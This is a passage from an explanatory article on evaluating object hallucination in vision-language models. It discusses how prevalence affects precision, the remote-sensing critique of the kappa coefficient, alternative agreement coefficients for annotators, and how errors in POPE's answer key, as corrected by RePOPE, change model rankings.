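That limit follows from the other model's scores. LLaVA-v1.3 found 99.2 percent of the present objects with a precision of 7.7 percent, so it made about 12 false positives for every present object. There must therefore be at least 12 absent objects for each present one, which puts the prevalence at 8 percent or less. At that prevalence, LLaVA-v1.5's precision of 58.7 percent and recall of 85.7 percent imply a false positive rate of about 5 percent or lower.

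Simply reweighting POPE's rates to a prevalence of at most 8 percent would predict a precision of no more than 28 percent for LLaVA-v1.5, less than half of what Kaul and colleagues measured. This is probably because the absent objects in two of POPE's three versions are common or usually appear in such scenes, whereas most of those in POPE-C are easy to rule out, such as a giraffe in a kitchen.

Both the kind and the number of absent objects therefore have to match the intended use. The earlier precisions of 25 and 61 percent apply to an equal mix of POPE's three kinds of "no" question. The random version is a better guide for a check of all 80 classes. Its false positive rates give precisions of 55 percent for InternVL2.5-26B and 86 percent for PaliGemma2-3B, while the adversarial rates give 17 and 50 percent. PaliGemma2-3B has the higher precision in every case, so the ranking of the two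 models is more reliable than either model's precision.

Recall also differed between the two tests, as Foody's caution would suggest. It fell from 90.8 to 85.7 percent for LLaVA-v1.5, and from 82.5 to 50.4 percent for a version of LLaVA-v1.3 that Kaul and colleagues trained to list objects before answering. The questions had the same form, but POPE-C includes images with fewer than three marked objects and asks about every object in the other images.

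Reweighting also magnifies sampling error. On the random version, PaliGemma2-3B hallucinated on only 10 of the 1,500 "no" questions, and Wilson's 95 percent interval for its false positive rate runs from 0.4 to 1.2 percent. If recall is exactly 79.7 percent and the questions are independent, the model's precision is between 98.5 and 99.5 percent on a balanced test, but between 77 and 92 percent at a prevalence of 5 percent. A tester who expects present objects to be rare should therefore ask mostly about absent ones.

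The prevalence may also be uncertain. A company can estimate it from a random sample of its logs. Without logs, a tester can calculate the prevalence at which the choice between two models would change. That point is about 40 percent for the F1 scores of InternVL2.5-26B and PaliGemma2-3B on POPE's average mix, so a tester who is confident that present objects make up less than a quarter of the questions can choose between them without a more exact figure.

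## Why did remote sensing turn against kappa, and should hallucination researchers?

A map that shows no change in a region where 4 percent of the land has changed is 96 percent accurate, but its kappa is zero. Results like this made the kappa coefficient attractive to remote-sensing researchers in the early 1980s, who wanted a single score that a common class could not inflate. Kappa became routine in map validation, and then leading researchers in the field turned against it. Papers on hallucination now report it too, often for the different purpose of showing that human annotators agree.

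### What kappa measures

Jacob Cohen introduced the coefficient in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that get the same label from both. When one of the two is a map and the other is the reference, this is simply overall accuracy. Chance agreement is what one would expect if both gave out their labels at random but kept their own totals. For yes/no labels from A and B:

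chance agreement = (A's share of yes × B's share of yes) + (A's share of no × B's share of no)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything lower. In this reference's first confusion matrix, the model answers yes to 110 of 200 questions, and the correct answer is yes for 100. Chance agreement is therefore 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50, or 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. For the map that shows no change, chance agreement is 0 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.96, or 0.96. This equals the map's accuracy, so its kappa is 0.

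### The case for kappa

*Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* (Foody, 2020) traces how kappa entered remote sensing. One of the first papers, by Congalton and Mead in 1983, used it to compare people who interpret aerial photographs, which is close to Cohen's purpose. Another paper from the same year applied it to maps made from Landsat satellite images, and that use spread.

Kappa's supporters argued mainly that it corrects for chance. They also argued that this correction makes maps with different numbers of classes comparable. Jiang and Liu (2011) discuss this claim and the criticism of it in *On Chance-Adjusted Measures for Accuracy Assessment in Remote Sensing Image Classification*. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common classes, but only a tenth of the time with ten, so an accuracy of 80 percent is more impressive with ten classes. If the map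 also uses all classes equally often, that accuracy gives a kappa of 0.60 with two classes and 0.78 with ten.

Kappa was also practical. Researchers could calculate it for each class separately and use its variance formula to test whether two maps differed significantly. They could interpret it with a scale that Landis and Koch had proposed in 1977, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (2020) reproduces: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

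### The case against it

Foody's central objection to kappa is that chance agreement is irrelevant to how accurate a map is. A label is right or wrong, and someone using the map has no reason to care whether a correct label came from skill or luck. Foody adds that per-class figures, variances and significance tests are also available for ordinary accuracy, so they are no reason to prefer kappa.

The objection about luck is somewhat weaker for a hallucination benchmark, because developers use benchmarks to judge a model's ability as well as to count its errors. A model that guesses will be right about half the time on yes/no questions, but much less often when it chooses among ten options, which is a good reason to adjust for guessing when comparing scores from the two kinds of test. But kappa is unnecessary on a balanced yes/no test, because chance agreement is always 0.50, whatever the model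 answers. Kappa then equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information. For example, InternVL2.5-26B's average accuracy of 89.5 percent on POPE becomes a kappa of 0.79.

Another problem on unbalanced tests is that kappa estimates chance agreement from the map's own totals as well as the reference's, as if the reference labels came from a second person who might also have been guessing. Foody suggests that 1 divided by the number of classes may be a better estimate, if chance needs adjusting for at all. In *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (1992) took a map with 76.6 percent accuracy and a kappa of 0.60, and got about 0.69 from two alternative corrections. These scores imply a chance agreement of about 0.42 under kappa and about 0.25 under the alternatives.

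Kappa is also hard to interpret. At an accuracy of 95 percent, it can lie anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900, a range that covers every level of the Landis–Koch scale. Foody gives a matrix for each extreme, both with 1,000 cases and 50 errors. In the matrix with the highest kappa, 475 cases are positive and the map labels all of them correctly. In the matrix with the lowest, 25 cases are positive, and the map misses all of them and wrongly labels 25 other cases as positive. The low value is appropriate for the second map, as Foody acknowledges, so the width of the range alone doesn't prove that kappa is misleading.

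Foody's example of a map that meets a demanding target is a better test. The map labels 95 percent of all cases correctly, including 40 of the 42 positives and 911 of the 958 negatives. Its kappa is just under 0.60, which counts as only "moderate". Foody regards this as unfair to a very accurate map. But 47 of the 87 places the map marks as positive are actually negative, so its precision is only 46 percent. For someone who visits those places, "moderate" is probably too generous. The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the map, although precision shows it more clearly.

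The same thing happens when only the prevalence changes. The table shows a labeller with 90 percent recall (also called sensitivity) and 90 percent specificity at four prevalences that Foody uses:

| Positive cases | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 90% |
| **10%** | 90% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 50% |
| **5%** | 90% | 0.82 | 0.43 | 32% |
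| **1%** | 90% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 8% |

When 5 percent of cases are positive, the labeller labels 14 percent of all cases positive. Chance agreement is then 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86, or 0.824, and kappa is 0.076 ÷ 0.176, or 0.43. The table shows that kappa depends substantially on prevalence, although some of its supporters had claimed that the two were largely independent. A reader who sees a kappa of 0.80 for one region and 0.43 for another can't tell whether the second map is worse or the class is rarer there.

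A benchmark kappa has the same defect. InternVL2.5-26B and PaliGemma2-3B have almost the same kappa on POPE's balanced test, 0.79 and 0.77. If only 5 percent of the questions were about present objects and the error rates stayed the same, the values would be 0.35 and 0.67. Kappa also stays the same if the numbers of hallucinations and omissions are swapped, because the formula treats the model's answers and the answer key alike. Recall and the false positive rate are more useful for scoring a model against an answer key, and the tester needs both to calculate kappa anyway.

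### Quantity and allocation disagreement

The best-known attack on kappa came from a former supporter, the geographer Robert Gilmore Pontius, who had proposed several variants of it in 2000. In *Death to Kappa*, Pontius and Millones (2011) examined five versions and called them "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the practical uses they had seen. They object to randomness as a standard of comparison. They also criticise researchers who calculate kappa from raw sample counts without first converting them into an estimate for the whole map. Hallucination researchers would make the same mistake if they pooled routine and hard requests without weights.

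As a replacement, they split the total error into two parts. Quantity disagreement is the error that arises because the map contains too much or too little of a class. Allocation disagreement is the error that arises because the map puts the class in the wrong places. For two classes:

quantity disagreement = difference between false positives and false negatives ÷ all cases

allocation disagreement = 2 × the smaller of the two ÷ all cases

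Pontius's lecture slides, *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, give an example with ten cases, in which a map has one correct positive, two false positives, three false negatives and four correct negatives. The map shows the class in three places, but it is actually present in four, so quantity disagreement is 10 percent. Swapping the two false positives with two of the false negatives would correct four cases, so allocation disagreement is 40 percent. Together they make up the total error of 50 percent.

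Another of Pontius's examples has two maps that differ from the same reference, one only in quantity and the other only in allocation. The second map has higher accuracy, but the first has higher kappa. Pontius declines to say which is better until someone states a purpose. If the purpose is to estimate the total area of the class, the second map is perfect because it has no quantity error.

The distinction between quantity and allocation disagreement is less useful for measuring hallucinations in a model's answers. In a forest map, an extra hectare in one place can make up for a missing hectare elsewhere if the user only wants the total. A dog invented in one photograph doesn't make up for a dog missed in another, unless someone is using the model to count how many photographs contain dogs. The formulas also don't distinguish hallucinations from omissions. Over 200 questions, 20 hallucinations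 and 10 omissions give 5 percent quantity disagreement and 10 percent allocation disagreement, and so do 10 hallucinations and 20 omissions. A safety report has to show which error is more common, and separate counts of the two errors do that.

### Why many researchers kept using it

The criticism only partly changed practice. Foody cites a review that found kappa in half of the relevant papers published after the 2011 critique. *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment* (Pontius, Francis and Millones, 2025) examined 200 articles that cited *Death to Kappa*. A quarter dropped kappa and added the disagreement measures, as the critique recommended, a quarter only dropped kappa, a quarter only added the measures, and a quarter did neither. Pontius also found a 2021 paper that cited the critique as evidence that kappa is an excellent statistic.

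Researchers still report kappa partly out of habit. Popular image-processing software calculates it automatically, and researchers who see it in earlier papers feel obliged to include it. Students also still learn it. The Virginia Tech online textbook chapter *Accuracy Assessment* includes an exercise that ends with calculating kappa.

A reasonable defence of kappa is that it is zero for any map that assigns every case to the same class, a failure that overall accuracy can hide. But balanced accuracy and recall also reveal this failure, so a researcher who reports accuracy for each class gains little by adding kappa.

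### When neither annotator is the reference

Foody accepts kappa only for measuring agreement among several interpreters who label the same places. Two people who read a model's answers and mark the ones with hallucinations are in the same situation. Neither person's labels count as the truth, so there is no recall or precision to calculate.

Annotators' agreement is useful as evidence that they are responding to something in the answers, but chance also produces agreement. Two people who each flag 5 percent of answers at random will agree on 90.5 percent of them, almost always because neither flagged the answer. A reader who doesn't allow for chance could mistake this agreement for careful work.

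Kappa still depends on how common hallucinations are, however. Suppose that each of two annotators catches 90 percent of the hallucinated answers and correctly clears 90 percent of the others, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82 percent of the answers whether hallucinations are common or rare, but their kappa falls from 0.64 when half the answers are hallucinated to 0.25 when 5 percent are. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Adding more annotators doesn't remove it. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) explains that it affects all kappa-like measures, including Fleiss' kappa, the usual version for three or more annotators.

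One explanation is that kappa overestimates how much people guess. Moss (2023) describes the "textbook case" argument that some cases are so clear that any competent judge will classify them correctly, so disagreement and any guessing are mostly limited to the hard cases. If a model describes a plain photograph of a red bus as "a red bus", two annotators who mark the answer as free of hallucinations have not agreed by luck. Kappa's chance term still covers all the answers, including the easy ones.

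### Alternatives to Cohen's formula

Several coefficients keep the form of Cohen's formula and change only the estimate of chance. Free-marginal kappa sets it at 1 divided by the number of categories, as Foody suggested for maps. With two categories, this is always 0.50. The statistician Kilem Gwet, who argued in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) that kappa is unstable and often difficult to interpret, developed another coefficient, called AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) gives its formula, which for two categories is:

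chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the average share of answers that the annotators flag. This estimate cannot exceed 0.50, and it shrinks as flags become rarer, whereas Cohen's estimate grows. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders because of kappa's known statistical problems.

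For the two annotators in the example, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Half the answers hallucinated | 5% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 82% | 82% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| **Free-marginal kappa** | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **AC1** | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| **If one annotator flags an answer, chance that the other does too** | 82% | 36% |

The last row suggests the paradox is less of a defect than its name implies. When hallucinations are rare, most of each annotator's flags are mistakes, and the other annotator usually doesn't repeat them. The annotators are as skilled as before, but their flags are much less dependable. Cohen's kappa falls accordingly, while AC1 rises. Kappa is misleading as a measure of the annotators' skill, or when compared across datasets with different shares of hallucinations.

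AC1 can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose two annotators each flag 25 of 1,000 answers as hallucinations and never flag the same one. They agree on 95 percent of the answers, and AC1 is 0.95, while kappa is −0.03. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) also found AC1 very close to the observed agreement when all of that agreement was in one category. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values, so the Landis–Koch labels don't apply to AC1.

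Kappa can also be higher when one annotator is stricter than the other. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 answers, 10 of which both flag. If each also flags 10 answers that the other clears, kappa is 0.38. If one strict annotator flags all 20 disputed answers, for a total of 30 against the other's 10, kappa rises to 0.41, even though the annotators now differ in how many hallucinations they see.

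*The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic* (Flight and Julious, 2015) recommends considering kappa together with the observed agreement, an adjusted kappa and the highest kappa possible given each annotator's totals. For the strict and the lenient annotator, that maximum is 0.41, because one flags 30 answers and the other flags 10, so they must disagree on at least 20. When each flags 20, the maximum is 1.

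Quantity and allocation disagreement are more useful for comparing annotators than for scoring models. With the strict annotator, all the disagreement is in quantity, and a clearer rule about what counts as a hallucination might remove most of it. When each annotator flags 20 answers, all the disagreement is in allocation. They disagree about which answers to flag, so telling one of them to be more lenient would not help.

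### What HALP's 0.89 means

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, Vallabha E G and colleagues (2026) try to predict hallucinations from a vision-language model's internal activations, after it has processed the image and question but before it writes anything. They trained small classifiers on data from eight models answering 10,000 questions. This required far more labels than people could easily provide, so they used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer contained a hallucination. To check GPT-4's labels, three experts independently labelled a stratified sample of 200 examples.

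Kogilathota and colleagues report "a Fleiss value of 0.89" for agreement among the experts and call it substantial, although it would be almost perfect on the Landis–Koch scale. Fleiss' kappa compares the average agreement between pairs of annotators with the agreement expected by chance, given the overall share of flags. GPT-4 matched the experts' consensus on 97 percent of the sample.

Kogilathota and colleagues give these figures without the share of the 200 answers that the experts flagged. Across the full set, the judge found hallucinations in about 6 to 13 percent of answers on average, depending on the type of question. A stratified sample could contain a similar share or, if the strata favoured hallucinated answers, a much larger one. The table shows two invented sets of results that both produce a value of 0.89:

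| Answers flagged by | Half of all labels are flags | A tenth of all labels are flags |
|---|---|---|
| **No expert** | 92 | 177 |
| **One expert** | 8 | 3 |
| **Two experts** | 8 | 3 |
| **All three experts** | 92 | 17 |
| **Disputed, out of all answers with a flag** | 16 of 108 (15%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |

With few flags, the value also depends on very few answers. Ten disputed answers instead of six would lower it from 0.89 to about 0.81. The 95 percent interval for a count of six is roughly 2 to 13, which corresponds to values from 0.96 down to 0.76. So 0.89 would not be clearly better than, say, 0.80 from another paper with a sample of the same size.

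The 97 percent agreement between GPT-4 and the experts also depends on the share of hallucinations. The two differed on about six of the 200 answers. If 20 answers were hallucinated, a judge that never flagged anything would match the experts' consensus on 90 percent of the sample. GPT-4's six differences could all be missed hallucinations, in which case it found only 14 of the 20, or all false alarms, in which case it found every one. Since the consensus serves as the reference here, the confusion matrix would show how many errors of each kind GPT-4 made, which a kappa between GPT-4 and the consensus would not.

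The four counts in each column of the table would be enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa, AC1 and the observed agreement among the experts. A paper should also report an interval for the coefficient and the number of answers each expert flagged, to show whether one was stricter than the others. It should explain how the sample was stratified. If hallucinated answers make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set, the counts need weights to describe agreement on the full set, where kappa will probably be lower.

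## What happens when the answer key is wrong?

Most of the error rates in the previous sections were calculated as if the benchmark's reference labels were correct. POPE takes its labels from COCO, whose annotators sometimes marked objects that were absent from the image and missed some that were present. For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two labellers recheck all 500 POPE images. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B falls from first place to tenth.

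### What the recheck found

For each question, the two labellers agreed on "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it isn't, and "ambiguous" if they could not settle whether it is present. The table shows how often they confirmed POPE's answer:

| POPE's answer | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes (same questions in all versions)** | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| **No, random** | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
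| **No, popular** | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| **No, adversarial** | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| **No, all versions** | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli and a kite as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels involve objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. In the ambiguous cases, it is unclear whether an object belongs to the category, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car. Neuhaus and Hein removed the ambiguous questions, but there are other ways to treat them.

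"Yes" labels are wrong more often partly because a photograph has fewer possible "yes" questions than "no" questions, so one error affects a larger share of them. Suppose an annotator marks four of the 80 classes in a photograph, one of them wrongly, and overlooks one object. The wrong mark gives one of the four possible "yes" questions a wrong answer, or 25 percent. The overlooked object does the same to one of the 76 possible "no" questions, or 1.3 percent. A question drawn at random from the 76 will rarely be about that object. The popular and adversarial versions ask about overlooked objects more often because they choose objects that are more likely to be in the photograph.

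### What a perfect model would score

Without the ambiguous questions, POPE's old key has 1,293 "yes" questions, but the correct answer to 139 of them is no. A model that always gave the labellers' answer would say yes to the other 1,154, so its measured recall would be 89 percent. On the adversarial version, 1,391 "no" questions remain, and 33 of them ask about objects that are present. The model would correctly answer yes to those 33, so its measured false positive rate would be 2.4 percent.

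A model that answered every unambiguous question correctly could reach a recall of at most 90.7 percent on the old key, even if it also answered yes to every ambiguous question that the key marks "yes." Five of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored higher, which they could do only by reporting objects that are not there. InternVL2.5-26B's recall of 93.5 percent, which looked like a strength, is partly a result of matching COCO's mistakes.

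### How the correction changed the ranking

With the corrected key, the number of hallucinations on the random version nearly doubles for most models. InternVL2.5-26B goes from 60 to 111, or from 4.0 to 6.9 percent of the questions about absent objects, because the 139 scooters and sprigs of parsley now count as absent and the model had said yes to many of them. On the popular version, the numbers change little. On the adversarial version, InternVL2.5-26B drops from 361 to 317 because many of its apparent hallucinations were about objects that are present or ambiguous.

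These shifts have a large effect on F1. The table gives averages over the three versions for five of the 17 models:

| Model | "Yes" answers, POPE | F1, POPE | Rank | F1, RePOPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **InternVL2.5-26B** | 54.0% | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| **Ovis2-4B** | 46.0% | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| **LLaVA-NeXT-Llama** | 52.2% | 89.3% | 7 | 89.8% | 16 |
| **InternVL2.5-78B** | 43.7% | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
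| **PaliGemma2-3B** | 41.2% | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |

The models that fall are the ones that answer "yes" most readily. On POPE, InternVL2.5-26B seemed to find 207 more objects than PaliGemma2-3B (1,402 against 1,195). On the random version of RePOPE, its lead is 93 (1,150 against 1,057). So more than half of the original lead came from questions whose "yes" label was wrong or ambiguous.

Correcting the key also changes the earlier comparison of these two models at different prevalences, which used the old labels. InternVL2.5-26B led on balanced accuracy by 89.5 to 88.5 percent. With the corrected labels, PaliGemma2-3B leads by 93.6 to 92.6 percent. It also has the higher accuracy whenever the object is present in less than about 55 percent of the questions, a threshold that was 46 percent with the old key.

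Some of the change in F1 comes from a change in the balance of "yes" and "no" questions. The correction removes ambiguous questions and changes other answers from "yes" to "no", so only about 43 percent of RePOPE's questions are about objects that are in the image. F1 depends on that share, and so does accuracy, as Neuhaus and Hein warn. Recalculating F1 from each model's recall and false positive rate, assuming an even split, puts InternVL2.5-26B eighth and InternVL2.5-78B third. The loss of balance therefore explains only a small part of the reversal.

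RePOPE has other limits. Two people made all the labelling decisions, and the paper gives only their consensus, so readers can't tell how often they initially disagreed. They could also both have made the same mistake. Correcting the labels doesn't make the test harder either. Many models now score above 90 percent on both kinds of question, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a benchmark with harder "no" questions, such as the one they built from DASH.

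### Independent and shared errors

Remote-sensing researchers who study how wrong reference labels distort measured accuracy mainly distinguish between independent and shared errors. Errors are independent if the reference is just as likely to be wrong where the map is right as where it is wrong. They are shared, or correlated, if the reference and the map tend to be wrong in the same places.

Tyukavina and colleagues give an example from work by Foody in which the map's errors are independent of the reference's. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 places have changed, and that the map labels 90 percent of each class correctly and the reference 95 percent. The reference then marks 230 places as changed, of which 190 have changed and 40 have not. The map also marks 171 of the 190 as changed, but only 4 of the 40, so its recall appears to be 175 ÷ 230, or 76.1 percent, although its true recall is 90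 percent.

Now suppose instead that all 50 of the reference's errors fall on places where the map is also wrong. The map then agrees with the reference on 180 real changes and on all 40 places that the reference wrongly marked. Its recall appears to be 220 ÷ 230, or 95.7 percent. The reference is just as accurate as before, but the errors now flatter the map:

| Measure | True value | Independent errors | Shared errors |
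|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 90.0% | 76.1% | 95.7% |
| **Precision** | 69.2% | 67.3% | 84.6% |
| **False positive rate** | 10.0% | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| **Accuracy** | 90.0% | 86.0% | 95.0% |

Less extreme cases than the shared column also matter. *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* (Foody, 2010) reports simulations in which a 10 percent error in the reference caused recall to be underestimated by 18.5 percent when the errors were independent and overestimated by 12.3 percent when they were correlated.

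Foody (2024) points out in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* that the reference labels and the map are likely to share errors when they come from similar processes. A field visit can reveal what a satellite image doesn't show, but the same features may mislead both the classifier and an interpreter who works from another image. Hallucination benchmarks are closer to the second situation because the annotator and the model work from the same photograph, so both can mistake a scooter for a motorcycle.

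Errors in POPE's answer key can hide some of a model's hallucinations and also count some of its correct answers as hallucinations. On the adversarial version of RePOPE, InternVL2.5-26B misses only 13 present objects. It must therefore have answered "yes" for at least 20 of the 33 present objects that the old key listed as absent, and those correct answers were counted as hallucinations. On the random version, its hallucination count rose by 51 after the correction, and only the 139 questions that the old key wrongly marked "yes" could have added any. At least 51 of its hallucinations, on more than a third of those 139 questions, had therefore been counted as correct. For PaliGemma2-3B, at most 29 hallucinations had been counted as correct.

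### Why rare classes suffer most

Independent errors lower apparent recall more as the class becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 places in the example had changed, the reference would mark about 9 or 10 of them as changed, along with about 50 unchanged places. Most of the places it marked would therefore be errors, and the map would agree with few of those. The apparent recall would fall to 23 percent, although the map still finds 90 percent of the real changes. In Foody's example, a map with 85 percent recall has an apparent recall of only 15 percent when the class is very rare. Errors in the reference therefore make apparent recall depend on prevalence, although recall measured against a perfect reference does not.

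Errors in the reference labels also distort estimates of area. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a deliberately extreme case in which a class covers 0.5 percent of a region and the reference labels are 80 percent accurate. The estimated area is 20.3 percent of the region, over 40 times the true figure, because the labels wrongly assign a fifth of the remaining area to the class.

For a good vision-language model, hallucinations are the rare class. Suppose a model finds 99 percent of present objects and hallucinates on 1 percent of questions about absent ones. On POPE's adversarial version without the ambiguous questions, it would answer yes for about 33 objects that are present but labelled absent, and about 14 that really are absent. Its measured false positive rate would be 3.3 percent, more than three times the true rate. If the developers halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall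 only to 2.8 percent, so the improvement would be hard to see.

*SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image and sends others for closer inspection. According to POPE's old key, 234 of the single-view answers were wrong. RePOPE corrects the label for 137 of these and removes another 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. The old key also made the system's reliability score look weaker than it is, partly because the score was expected to predict COCO's labeling mistakes. With the corrected labels, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one rises from about 80 to about 89 percent.

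### When a wrong key reverses a comparison

Errors in the answer key that are independent of the models' errors cannot reverse a ranking by balanced accuracy, because they shrink the difference between recall and false positive rate by the same factor for every model. The reversal between InternVL2.5-26B and PaliGemma2-3B must therefore come from errors in the key that one model shares more than the other, from the ambiguous questions, or from both.

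Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation in which Radoux and Bogaert created maps with true accuracies from 80 to 93 percent, then gave each map its own reference dataset, in which half the errors matched that map's errors. Each map ranked first when judged against its own reference, even when another map was up to 13 points more accurate. A benchmark whose answer key comes from one of the models being tested could favor that model in the same way.

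A larger test doesn't fix errors in the answer key, because it reduces sampling error but not bias. Radoux and Bogaert found that 100 places with 99 percent accurate labels gave a better estimate of overall accuracy than 10,000 places with 95 percent accurate ones. For example, if a map is 90 percent accurate and errors are independent, the small sample has a standard error of about 3 points and a bias of 0.8 points, while the large one has almost no sampling error but a bias of 4 points.

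### Ways to repair a key

The most direct remedy is to take the answers from a better source. Map validators can visit a site or buy a sharper image. Benchmark builders can't do this for a photograph from the web, but they can stage a scene or edit an object out of a picture so that they know the correct answer in advance. Each image takes work, and edited pictures may not resemble the ones users upload.

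Two or more people can also label the same cases without seeing each other's answers, the existing label or the model's answer. Stehman and Foody recommend this for a random subset of places as a routine quality check. Labellers who know the map's answer may be biased towards it, in which case their errors would no longer be independent of the map's. Map makers often have interpreters label separately and then discuss only the cases on which they differ. Labelling each of POPE's distinct questions twice would take up to 12,000 judgements.

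Extra labellers help most when their mistakes are independent. If three people are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 97 percent of the time. But if all three think that a scooter is a motorcycle, the majority vote is wrong too. McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues (2018) found in *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators* that bias grew with fewer interpreters and with stronger correlations among them. Ignoring interpreter error also made standard errors too small by a factor of up to 2.3, so a reported margin of 1 point could really be as large as 2.3 points.

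Auditing a random sample of the key takes much less work than rechecking all of it. If a benchmark builder rechecked 200 of POPE's "yes" labels and found 19 wrong, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the error rate would be about 6 to 14 percent. The audit would not correct the key, but it would give the builder enough reason to warn readers against ranking models whose scores differ by 1 point.

The sample has to be random. Rechecking just the apparent errors, where a model and the key disagree, finds the key's mistakes that count against the model but misses the ones that count in its favor. It would have credited InternVL2.5-26B with its correct reports of people behind glass, but left uncorrected every scooter that both the model and the key called a motorcycle. The model's score would have risen by more than it should.

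The builder can also use an audit to adjust the scores. If the model's errors are independent of the key's, and the key's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rates, much as it can for an automatic judge. If the model and the key may share errors, the builder needs a small set of nearly perfect labels, perhaps a few hundred, to measure how often both are wrong together. Latent class analysis needs no trusted labels, because it infers the likely truth from the pattern of agreement among several classifiers. Foody notes that it can handle correlated errors, but the analyst has to model the correlation properly, which may be hard for vision-language models that learned from similar data.

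### PVFH-Bench's audit of its own key

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows what a modest audit can settle. It tests whether models accept a false premise about an object that resembles something in the picture. For example, if a photograph shows a newspaper, the question may ask whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the answer key by naming one object that is present and a similar one that is absent in each of 258 COCO images.

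Wang and colleagues then had people check a stratified sample of 200 test items. Without the repeats, 41 of 43 "present" labels and 113 of 114 "absent" labels were valid. The Wilson intervals for the error rates are 1 to 16 percent for "present" labels and 0.2 to 5 percent for "absent" labels. The checkers verified existing labels instead of labelling blind, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

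This is good enough for the main result. On average, the ten models failed to reject the false premise in 56 percent of the core questions, and a 5 percent error in the key could not explain that. The ranking calls for more caution because Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the key and also came first. It stayed first when Wang and colleagues regraded the answers with GPT-5.4-mini. The regrading addresses possible bias in the grading, but it used the same key.

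Some results suggest that this advantage is small. When asked directly whether the similar object was in the image, Qwen3.5-Plus contradicted its own key 20 percent of the time, and three other models contradicted it less often. A key from a second model would test this properly, as would blind human labels for all 258 images, which would be inexpensive for a set this small.

### Who uses the corrected labels?

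RePOPE's labels have been public since 2025, but researchers have adopted them unevenly. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses them for the COCO part of POPE. RePOPE does not cover the versions of POPE built on two other image collections. *SpecLook* reports results with both the original and corrected labels, and its lead over a rival method on the adversarial version grows from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8 with the corrected ones.

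Other papers from 2026 still describe the original test. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) uses the "official" 3,000 questions per version, and *ESC* (2026) lists all 9,000. *Beyond Logits* (2026) describes POPE's construction without mentioning the correction. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites DASH but not RePOPE, which is by the same researchers as DASH. These few papers are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of the field has switched to RePOPE.

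The old key is a particular problem for papers that try to reduce hallucination. If a method stops a model from calling a scooter a motorcycle, the old key counts the improvement as an omission. Researchers who saved their models' answers can check for this by regrading them with RePOPE, without rerunning the models.

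## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Researchers can correct an answer key only where they can determine the right answer. When Neuhaus and Hein's two labellers rechecked POPE, they could not settle about 14 percent of the "yes" questions and removed them. Other benchmark builders ask several annotators and take a majority vote. Whether removal or voting makes sense depends on why the annotators disagree.

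### Three causes of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. For example, a tired annotator might miss an umbrella that the model invented in the fourth sentence of a long description, while a colleague catches it. The annotator would usually correct this kind of error after a second look.

In other cases the image is ambiguous. If a distant shape could be a dog or a bag, two careful annotators can reach different conclusions, and nobody can tell from the photograph which one is wrong.

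Annotators can also see the same thing but disagree because the definition allows two answers. Two annotators who both recognise a teddy bear may answer "Is there a bear in the image?" differently. Neither is wrong, and a sharper photograph would not resolve the disagreement.

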